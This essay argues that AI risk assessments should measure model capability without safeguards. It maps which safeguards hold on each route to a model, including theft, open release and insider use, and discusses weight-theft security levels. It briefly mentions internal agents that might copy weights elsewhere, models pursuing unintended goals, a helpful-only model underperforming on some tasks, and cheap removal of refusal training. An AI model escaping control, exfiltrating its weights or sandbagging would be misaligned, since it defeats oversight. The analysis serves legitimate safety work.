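# Weight theft, open release and internal use as reasons to measure AI risk without safeguards

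## What refusals and filters do, and what capability without them means

Before a company releases a large AI model, it usually tries to estimate how much harm the model could help people do, or could do on its own. Biological weapons and cyberattacks get much of the attention. Companies also add safeguards, measures that keep people from using a capable model for harm or keep the model itself from doing harm. A risk assessor can therefore measure either what the model can do or what it can do while the safeguards are working. The two can differ greatly, and which one to measure depends on how a given person gets access to the model.

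### Where each safeguard sits

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's output improves. To run the model, a computer converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer, to predict the next fragment of text. This requires powerful chips and fairly ordinary software, but no further help from the developer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can therefore run the model, and can also train it further to change how it behaves.

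Most people use a model without having a copy of it. They send requests through an API, a service that passes them to the model on the developer's machines. Chat apps work in much the same way. There are three other ways to get access. Someone can steal the weights. The developer can publish them, which makes the model open-weight. The developer's own staff and software agents can also use the model inside the company.

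Developers train a model on harmful requests until it declines them, and this training changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge. A stolen copy will therefore still refuse at first, but the thief can retrain it. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) assumes that anyone who controls the weights can easily disable the safeguards.

Blocking classifiers are separate programs that screen requests or answers and stop the harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two configurations of its Claude model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter on Fable 5. A small detector checks all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while working on a request. If the detector finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to another language model that Anthropic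 has trained to judge such cases, and the filter uses both results to decide whether to block. When it blocks a request in the chat apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. In the API, a blocked request fails by default and returns a category as the reason.

None of this machinery is part of Fable's weights. A thief who copied only the weights would not get the detector or the judging model, and would have no reason to steal them separately.

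Account bans and identity checks are even further removed from the model, because they are decisions about customers that the developer enforces on its own service. For example, Anthropic runs verification programmes that relax the filters for vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic also announced at Fable 5's launch that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days. This is partly to catch attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests, which is only possible when the company can see those requests.

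### One model with and without its filters

Unmitigated capability is what a determined user can get from a model when no safeguard restrains it, and mitigated capability is what a user can get with the safeguards working. The distinction matters outside testing because Anthropic sells access to both kinds of capability.

In June 2026, as one step in a longer staged release, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software. The two have the "same underlying model weights", according to the June system card, but different filtering. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, presents them as two configurations of one model, with more permissive safeguards on Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, also describes the current pair as "the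 same underlying model". Only the June wording mentions weights, but it's hard to see what else the later wording could mean.

ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, gives one measure of how much difference the filters make. It covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the bug, and has to build a working attack. Automatic checks score it on 16 steps, from causing a crash to executing any code the attacker chooses. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 captured 78% of the available steps, against 40% for Opus 4.8, and it reached full code execution in more than half of the 41 environments. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300.

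On most interfaces, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, and it published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. A person who holds the weights can therefore get 78% on this benchmark, while an ordinary customer using the same model can get about 40%.

That second figure applies to a customer who isn't trying to get round the filter. Anthropic noted that the cyber evaluations it charted for Fable 5 at launch involved no attempts at evasion. It tested evasion separately. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards across the board) in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief initial testing. These are good results for a filter, but they also mean that mitigated capability always depends on the user's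 skill and patience, which a single score doesn't reflect.

What users can get from a model with safeguards also depends on the date. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 7 August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Ordinary customers could then get far more biology out of Fable 5 without Anthropic training a new model. In September Anthropic also loosened a cyber restriction, letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code for all users.

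The gap between what filtered users get and what the weights can do can also widen when the filters don't change. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* still lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for most flagged cyber queries, the same model as in June. But the score on CVE Rediscovery, one of the cybersecurity tests on that page, rose from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 to 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. Anyone with the weights gets that improvement, but a user whose query is sent to Opus 4.8 doesn't. A careless reader could miss this because the cybersecurity rows of the Fable 5.2 table show Mythos 5.2 scores. Anthropic labels them, and a person judging a risk assessment should look for such labels before comparing scores.

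Outsiders who test the public product measure its mitigated capability or, in the worst case, the capability of a different model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the model refused some of their prompts or the filters sent them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%.

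At launch, Anthropic planned an access programme that would lift Mythos's biology and chemistry filters for biology researchers but keep its cyber filters. Lifting filters doesn't remove the refusals stored in the model's weights, so Anthropic did much of its weapons testing on a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with all requests. Even this version showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic thought there were too few to change its conclusions. Testers can also miss a prompt or tool that a patient attacker would find. Helpful-only scores are therefore a lower bound on what the model can do without safeguards.

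### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog about AI companies' safety practices, distinguishes between a developer's argument that its model cannot do the dangerous thing and the argument that the model is safe even if it can.

The practical advantage of the inability argument is that it covers every access route at once. If a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, it can't help a thief or a rogue employee either, whether or not the filters are on. For misuse by outsiders, the safeguards argument requires evidence that the developer can stop people from misusing the model through the API, and separate evidence that it can stop them from getting the weights. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, since even an excellent API classifier can't stop misuse by someone who has downloaded the weights.

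Within about three months in 2025, four leading companies went from arguing that their models lacked dangerous biological weapons capabilities to arguing that safeguards prevented their misuse. Anthropic made the change in May with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI in July with ChatGPT Agent and again in August with GPT-5, and Google DeepMind in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. xAI released Grok 4 in July and announced in August that the model had dangerous capabilities and required safeguards. The companies had said that the models just before these, such as Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-pro, lacked the dangerous capabilities.

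Stein-Perlman thinks the companies' published test results never supported their earlier claims. He points out that frontier models were already beating almost all expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialities. If he is right, the change in the summer of 2025 was partly in the models and partly in what the companies were prepared to admit. He is a critic of these companies and these are his own judgments, but the models and months are specific enough for anyone to check.

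The new position was also cautious. According to Stein-Perlman, the companies accepted that their best models *might* substantially help extremists, though not states, to create bioweapons. A commenter under the post, aog, objected to the "not states" part because OpenAI had already reported that an earlier product, Deep Research, could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. Stein-Perlman answered that OpenAI had called Deep Research safe and had said it needed safeguards only with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The term "dangerous capability" has no meaning unless it is clear who would be getting the help.

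The evidence behind the new argument varied a lot between companies. Stein-Perlman judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence for their classifiers, though not a complete case. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about how robust its safeguards were. xAI claimed to have "filters" without explaining them, and its model did not refuse direct requests about synthesising the nerve agent sarin, though Stein-Perlman concedes that the filters may have been deliberately narrow.

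Both arguments are still in use, sometimes in the same document. In the June 2026 card, Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 would significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, so it treated the model as if it would and relied on safeguards. For novel weapons, it made the inability argument, judging that the model could not replace the rare experts such work requires. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and added new classifiers as a precaution.

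Once a company has safeguards in place that it considers sufficient, it has less reason to find out exactly how capable the model is. Anthropic says in its system card that where it has put the necessary mitigations in place, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. That is reasonable for API customers, but much less so for anyone who reaches the model some other way, because the risk they pose depends on what the model can do without safeguards. In the same card, Anthropic acknowledges that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

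For cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic ran the capability tests in the June card with safeguards off, and described capability without safeguards as "most relevant to our risk assessment".

One objection to measuring risk without safeguards is that capability is only part of risk. A model that could help build a weapon is less dangerous if nobody malicious can run it, and an assessment that left this out would overstate the danger, perhaps badly. The two main arguments against worst-case measurement both build on this objection. They are that developers can keep the weights secure, and that they can widen access in stages, checking what happens after each step before taking the next. The strength of these arguments depends on evidence about thefts, leaks, releases and internal use. The same evidence can test the thesis that a risk assessment should rest on capability without safeguards,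 and that a safeguard should lower the estimate only for the access routes where it operates.

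## Working out which safeguards hold on each route to a model

Before giving credit for a safeguard, an assessor has to know which users it restrains. The table gives a first answer for refusal training, blocking classifiers, account monitoring and the developer's ability to withdraw the model. "Holds" means the safeguard operates and the user can't switch it off, although it may still fail. "Removable" means somebody on that route can strip it out or turn it off.

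| Route | Refusal training | Classifiers | Account monitoring | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | Holds | Holds, except for exempt customers | Holds, with some exceptions | Holds |
| Theft | Removable | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Open release | Removable | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Staff and contractors | Removable | Removable | Removable | Holds |
| Internal agents | Removable | Removable | Removable | Holds, unless the agent copies the weights elsewhere |

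### What the table leaves out

Even ordinary API customers can sometimes get past the safeguards. According to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers still succeed about half the time when given ten attempts. But the developer can notice misuse and respond. In September, Anthropic (2026) published case studies of people it had observed abusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026.

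Some customers have fewer safeguards than the API row lists. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. A few hundred other users also had exemptions. Claude Gov, a version for US government users with security clearances, runs without those classifiers and refuses less, and Anthropic did not monitor how people used it. The clearances and the isolated government networks are also safeguards, perhaps good ones, but an assessor can't count classifiers that aren't running, so it would be better to give these users their own row.

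Theft and open release have identical rows because in both cases somebody outside the company has a copy. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list what a company can do after launch if it hosts the model itself: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, cut users off, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The company can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. The copy's refusal training is also cheap to undo. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but people who download them don't have to run it.

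Unlike open release, theft can happen without the developer knowing, because the thief may keep quiet about it. An assessor therefore can't leave theft out just because there is no sign of it.

Staff and contractors are harder to classify because the company still runs the model and could keep every safeguard on, but somebody can turn them off, sometimes without anyone else noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

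Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. For insiders, Google relies on baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions, which it considers enough for the misuse risks it tracks. The contractor episode gives some reason to doubt that these controls are enough. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concluded that many of those vendors could not have screened out even attackers with limited resources. Google's own checks may well be better, but an assessor would want evidence.

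Companies usually monitor only part of what their internal agents do. In February, Anthropic had an AI supervisor checking at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of its employees. By the end of August, it had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic deliberately runs its cyber tests with safeguards off. Refusal training and misuse classifiers also do little to address agents that act harmfully without being asked to.

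### Why withdrawing a model doesn't end the risk

The withdrawal column is easy to misread. Taking a model off the market sounds final, but the developer still has the weights. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, drew attention to this in January 2025. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* contains an argument that comes down to five premises:

1. Companies' safety policies, and much of the work of outside evaluators, centre on testing a model before its public release.
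2. This timing suits products that mainly endanger the people who buy them, such as cars and toys. It would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or from mass adoption.
3. A powerful model can also endanger the public before its release. Outsiders can steal it, employees can misuse it, and the model can pursue goals that nobody intended, either during training or while it works inside the company.
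4. A test just before release comes too late for harm that happens during training or internal use, and it does little about theft.
5. Closing the API ends misuse through the API, and stopping internal use ends misuse there. Neither ends the risk of theft, which remains for as long as the company has the weights and its security is weak.

METR concluded that companies should test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and should secure their weights before building more powerful models. It also asked for better forecasts of future models' capabilities and more openness about models that are not public. It called testing before release necessary but insufficient.

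This argument is strictly about when to test a model, but it also bears on which version to test. A company that tests months before launch may not have finished the classifiers it will launch with, so an early test mostly measures the model itself. And if the model could be stolen at any point in its existence, an assessor needs to know what it can do without safeguards, since the thief would get the model without them.

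A company could end the risk from possessing a model's weights by deleting them, unless someone had already copied them. But companies have reasons to keep old models. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models it deploys for significant internal use after making that promise, for at least the lifetime of the company. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first of its models to go through the full retirement process that Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes. A thief would gain little from a model that old, but the promise also covers much stronger models.

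A case from August 2026 fits METR's argument even more closely. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that it had no current plans to release. The model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and The Next Web reports that it had not been through Anthropic's full suite of pre-deployment tests. Customers could not misuse Model 2 through the API, but staff or anyone who stole it could still misuse it. A company that waited for a planned release before starting its tests might never have assessed the model.

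### Adding the routes together

The table shows which safeguards count on each route, but not how much each route matters. For that an assessor needs two estimates per route. One is the probability that people who want to do harm gain access that way, written $p_r$ for route $r$. The other is the harm they could then do with the safeguards that still hold there, $H_r$. Expected harm is the sum over all the routes:

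$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_r p_r \times H_r$$

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. A closed model has two routes, the API and theft. If every harmful actor had unrestricted access, they would cause 100 units of harm. Anyone can sign up for the API, so the probability of access is 1, but the API safeguards stop 99% of the harm and leave 1 unit. There is also a 5% chance that stolen weights reach the same actors. None of the safeguards would stop them in that case, so theft adds 5% of 100, or 5 units, for a total of 6.

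If the company halves its API failures, the total falls to 5.5, a cut of about 8%. If it halves the probability of theft, the total falls to 3.5, a cut of about 42%. Both terms contain the same 100 units, so theft is the larger term whenever its probability (here 5%) is higher than the API failure rate (here 1%), which is the share of harm that the API safeguards let through. If a company keeps improving its classifiers but not its security, each further improvement will therefore reduce the total by less.

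The 99% figure most needs checking. In May 2025, Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 10% to 20% of days, or less. If attackers could do all their damage on those days, the API failure rate would be as high as 10% to 20%, and the API would contribute 10 to 20 units, compared with 5 for theft.

By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since it launched its upgraded classifiers, although fixing the ones its own testers found had taken longer than it hoped. It also expects that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so a jailbreak that works for a day would give only part of the help. The finding that attackers succeed about half the time in ten attempts therefore can't go straight into the formula, because it measures whether an attacker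 gets through, not how much useful help they get.

Still, Anthropic considers a public jailbreak the most likely way for someone to get sustained help with such a weapon, and theft less likely. It published no probabilities, so readers can't tell how much less likely theft is, but there are some outside estimates for theft.

The 100 units are probably an underestimate, because even tests without safeguards give a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how large the gap can be. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one kind of memory bug in an early run of CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark. With better supporting software from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

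Evaluators can partly make up for this by using resources attackers don't have, such as helpful-only models. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a leak of the weights removes most of that advantage. A thief can also keep improving the supporting software long after the assessment ends. The harm from unrestricted access appears in both terms, so an assessor who underestimates it by half also underestimates the total by half, however good the estimates of the safeguards are.

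The risk from this invented model is 6 units of harm. An assessor who tested only the API version would report 1, and one who treated the model's capability without safeguards as the whole risk would report 100. For a closed model, capability without safeguards is one factor in the risk, weighted by the chance of access. The assessor still has to measure that capability to calculate the risk.

With open release, the probability of access is 1, so the expected harm is the full 100. The thesis therefore holds exactly, and the assessment should rest on what the model can do without safeguards. The probability also stays at 1 because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can recall weights after release, so a developer that discovers a mistake can't correct it in the copies already released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*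 (2026) accordingly lists testing for worst-case misuse before release as a priority, which includes deliberately retraining the model for harm.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, draw much the same division without any arithmetic. They combine tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities before safeguards are added and whether it reliably refuses dangerous requests afterwards. A model without dangerous capabilities that refuses reliably is likely safe for both an API and open release. If such a model refuses poorly, it may still be safe to deploy, but the company's safeguards aren't ready for a more capable successor. A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be safe behind a restricted API, but its weights must stay private. A dangerous model that refuses poorly needs stronger safeguards before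 any deployment.

Bowen and colleagues add that a company whose dangerous model refuses reliably should invest in preventing theft. The formula makes this recommendation more demanding. In the example, theft accounted for five-sixths of the expected harm even though the model's API safeguards were excellent.

### Where the sum can go wrong

Adding the terms counts some of the harm twice. If stolen weights reach everyone who wants them, those people no longer need the API. The exact figure in the example is 5.95 units (a 5% chance of 100 units plus a 95% chance of 1 unit), while the simple sum is 6. This makes little difference when theft is unlikely, but if theft were certain, the simple sum would be 101 units instead of 100.

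A more serious problem is that one route can lead to another. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which could be reached this way for about two weeks without classifiers to block biological content. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights. An assessor who had estimated contractor misuse and API misuse separately, each with its own safeguards, would have missed the combination.

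API access can also produce something close to a stolen copy through distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model may pick up dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, thought distillation was by far the most worrying thing the contractors could have done with their key. A distilled copy may be weaker than the original, so its estimated harm should be lower. The probability of distillation depends on how well the developer monitors API accounts, so a monitoring failure adds to the expected harm from both API misuse and distilled copies.

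A more capable model is also more likely to be stolen, because it is more valuable to attackers. Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April 2026 partly because it judged that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. In the example, a new model that could do twice the harm would raise the theft term from 5 to 10 units if the probability of theft stayed at 5%, and to 16 if attackers' extra interest raised the probability to 8%. An assessor who reuses last year's theft estimate for this year's model will probably underestimate the theft term.

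For biological weapons, at least, the actors able to steal a model may not be the ones who would gain most from it. Google expects groups with low or medium resources to gain the most from a model's help with such weapons, but thinks they are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. A state might manage the theft but have less need of the model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that sophisticated actors in general may find it easier to pursue their goals directly, as long as a model doesn't greatly exceed human ability.

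The harm from a theft depends on what the thief does with the model. Anthropic distinguishes between an attacker who keeps a private copy and one who makes a version without safeguards widely available. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one theft in five leads to wide availability and causes the full 100 units of harm, while a thief with a private copy causes 10. The average harm from a theft is then 28 units, and a 5% chance of theft adds 1.4 to the model's total, which drops from 6 to 2.4. Halving the probability of theft now cuts the total by 29%, only somewhat more than the 21% cut from halving API failures.

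Anthropic thinks stolen weights are unlikely to spread, partly because the thief would have to make the model generally available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. It seems plausible that Anthropic would notice, but less plausible that it could shut the model down once people have downloaded copies, since a leaked model is then as hard to recall as a published one. A public service running the stolen model on rented chips would be easier to shut down.

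The assumption is more plausible for cyberattacks. Google notes that a model able to greatly assist cyberattacks might interest well-resourced state actors. A state that steals such a model can use it for its own attacks without passing it on, and the 10 units for a private copy would then be much too low. An assessor should therefore do the calculation separately for biology and for cyber, even for the same model with the same security.

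Finally, the sum covers only the routes that someone listed, so a missing route counts as zero. Anthropic's February report listed eight ways in which an attacker might get sustained help with a chemical or biological weapon, one of them redacted, and rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible. The report did not cover the human feedback platforms, where the classifiers were off. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

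## Estimating how likely the weights are to be stolen

The theft term in the sum needs a probability, and Anthropic has not published one for its own models. The usual starting point is a framework from the American research organisation RAND (2024), which often works on national security. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, about how someone could steal a leading model's weights and what would stop them. The framework has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of attacker. An assessor can use it to work out which attackers a company can expect to stop, but it doesn't give the probability of a theft.

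### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories are fairly ordinary hacking. An attacker can run unauthorised code on the company's machines, get hold of valid credentials, break the access-control system, or get round the main defences, perhaps because somebody left a copy of the weights in a less protected place. Another four are spying on networks and signals, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting, bribing or blackmailing people. The ninth covers attacks specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software.

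The AI category also includes distillation. An assessor who has already counted it under the API should leave it out of the theft estimate.

Most of the attack vectors on RAND's list are not speculative. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that the method had succeeded in a real attack. Without that evidence, it included the vector only if most of the experts who commented thought the method was likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for unpublished cases.

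The table shows which attackers a system at each level can probably stop. Each class of attacker has all the abilities of the classes listed above it.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups on a low-priority job |
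| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Rare state operations tailored to one target |

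At SL3, a company keeps the weights in a few central places, gives fewer people access, and lets them use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. It also has two independent layers of security, in case one fails. SL4 adds isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND describes these lists as estimated minimum requirements, not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a company could adopt every measure for a level and still fail to stop the attackers that the level is meant for.

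RAND's experts also scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score describes the chance that one operation by the most capable attacker in the class succeeds at one step against an average technology company with SL1 defences. This differs from the probability of theft, which could be lower because the attacker may need several more steps to reach the weights and a leading AI company should have better defences, or higher because the attacker can try more than once.

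The experts agreed much more about the three weaker classes of attacker, which include criminals, than about the two classes that include states. The framework therefore has the least support for the attackers most likely to succeed. The experts also agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has researched how the two companies protect themselves, told the Financial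 Times that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

Whether a company is at SL3 or just below it matters for criminals and insiders, the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. It matters much less for states, since neither company has reached SL4 according to any of these accounts. Reuters could not verify the report, and the rating comes from unnamed people, so an assessor should treat it as informed hearsay.

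Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a real weakness, because much of what separates SL2 from SL3 is hard to see from outside, such as how many people can reach the weights and whether anyone reviews the logs. An outside reviewer could miss good controls and rate the company too low, but could also miss a badly configured server and rate it too high.

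The objection also does little to weaken the finding about states, because Anthropic had already made a similar admission in its August 2026 risk report. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises the report's appendix on weight security, Anthropic's protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several new zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) into one attack. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that higher standard.

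Anthropic still has some defence against attackers it considers out of scope. It lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights, hardware security keys and limits on outgoing bandwidth. The bandwidth limits make theft slower because the weights are large, and RAND puts those of frontier models in the terabytes. Two terabytes leaving at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, which would give the company time to notice. However, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so an outside reader can't tell which controls have known weaknesses.

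Anthropic gives three reasons why it expects protecting the weights to get harder:

1. It is adding computing power from providers with uneven security, which gives attackers more places to try.
2. Models are improving faster than defences, so they attract attackers more capable than the company can reliably stop.
3. Tighter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get unrestricted use of a model by other means, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

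The third reason complicates the sum over access routes, because better API safeguards reduce the API term but may also push some attackers towards theft. An assessor who lowers the API estimate should at least consider raising the theft estimate.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out another limitation of the rating: it applies to the companies, not to individual models. RAND lists five environments where a company may need to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public API, and the premises of another organisation that runs the model. A model in all five is only as secure as the least secure of them, but a new model that has never left a single research cluster may be harder to steal than the company's rating suggests.

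### The dispute over sophisticated insiders

Anthropic has its own scale, the AI Safety Levels, and its ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it explained that its earlier standard, ASL-2, included defences against opportunistic attempts at theft. About a week before activation, Anthropic changed its policy so that the new security standard did not have to protect against "sophisticated insiders", defined as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered protection against insiders without such access.

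RAND's SL3, by contrast, has a key goal of reducing insider risk, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. That may partly explain the "just below" rating, though the press accounts don't give the reviewers' reasoning.

The exclusion led to a public argument over who counts as an insider. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the case against the company in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025). "RSP" is the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic sets out these standards. His argument has four steps:

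1. The policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. With a senior executive's approval, an espionage team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

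If all four steps are right, Anthropic is breaking its promise, unless employees of the cloud providers count as insiders. Habryka thought that definition was too broad, and everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss specific partners. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said the May change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft at AI's current level. His impression was that Anthropic was still highly protected against partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights.

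They also disagreed about how many people count as "sophisticated insiders". Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading of the term covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber the outsiders in this group. The number matters because an attacker could bribe, threaten or impersonate any of these people.

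Habryka guessed there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three cloud companies had an espionage team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak argued that even 6% was far too high, since the executives would face prison and their company would suffer permanent damage. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers committed emissions fraud despite similar risks. He didn't think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, but he objected that its policy promised more than the company could deliver.

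Karnofsky seems right that a cloud company is unlikely to steal the weights. But whichever reading of the policy is correct, both sides accept that ASL-3 doesn't cover theft by people with authorised access to the weights. A company's statement that it meets ASL-3 is therefore no evidence that it can stop those people from stealing them.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is a claim about capability, so checking it requires testing the model without safeguards. The assumption was reasonable for many models in 2025, but it is much harder to accept for Mythos 5, given its results on ExploitBench.

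Karnofsky was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups, and thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat. He added that this could change with more capable models.

### Leaks, stolen secrets and breaches

Past incidents could in principle provide a base rate. There are few of them, though, and they differ in what the attackers took.

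RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and the second was a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both leaks began with someone who had legitimate access. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. These cases are good evidence that copies in other people's hands are hard to control, but weak evidence about whether hackers could take weights that a developer keeps to itself.

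People have stolen valuable files from companies with large security teams. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Neither case involved the weights of a frontier model, which are much larger than source code or documents and therefore harder to move unnoticed.

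Some breaches do not lead to theft of weights. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 could use the model but did not get its weights. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public did not learn of the breach until The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

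As of early December 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed that hackers or spies stole the weights of a closed frontier model. This is limited evidence of good security, because thieves may keep quiet and companies may not disclose breaches, as the OpenAI case shows. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

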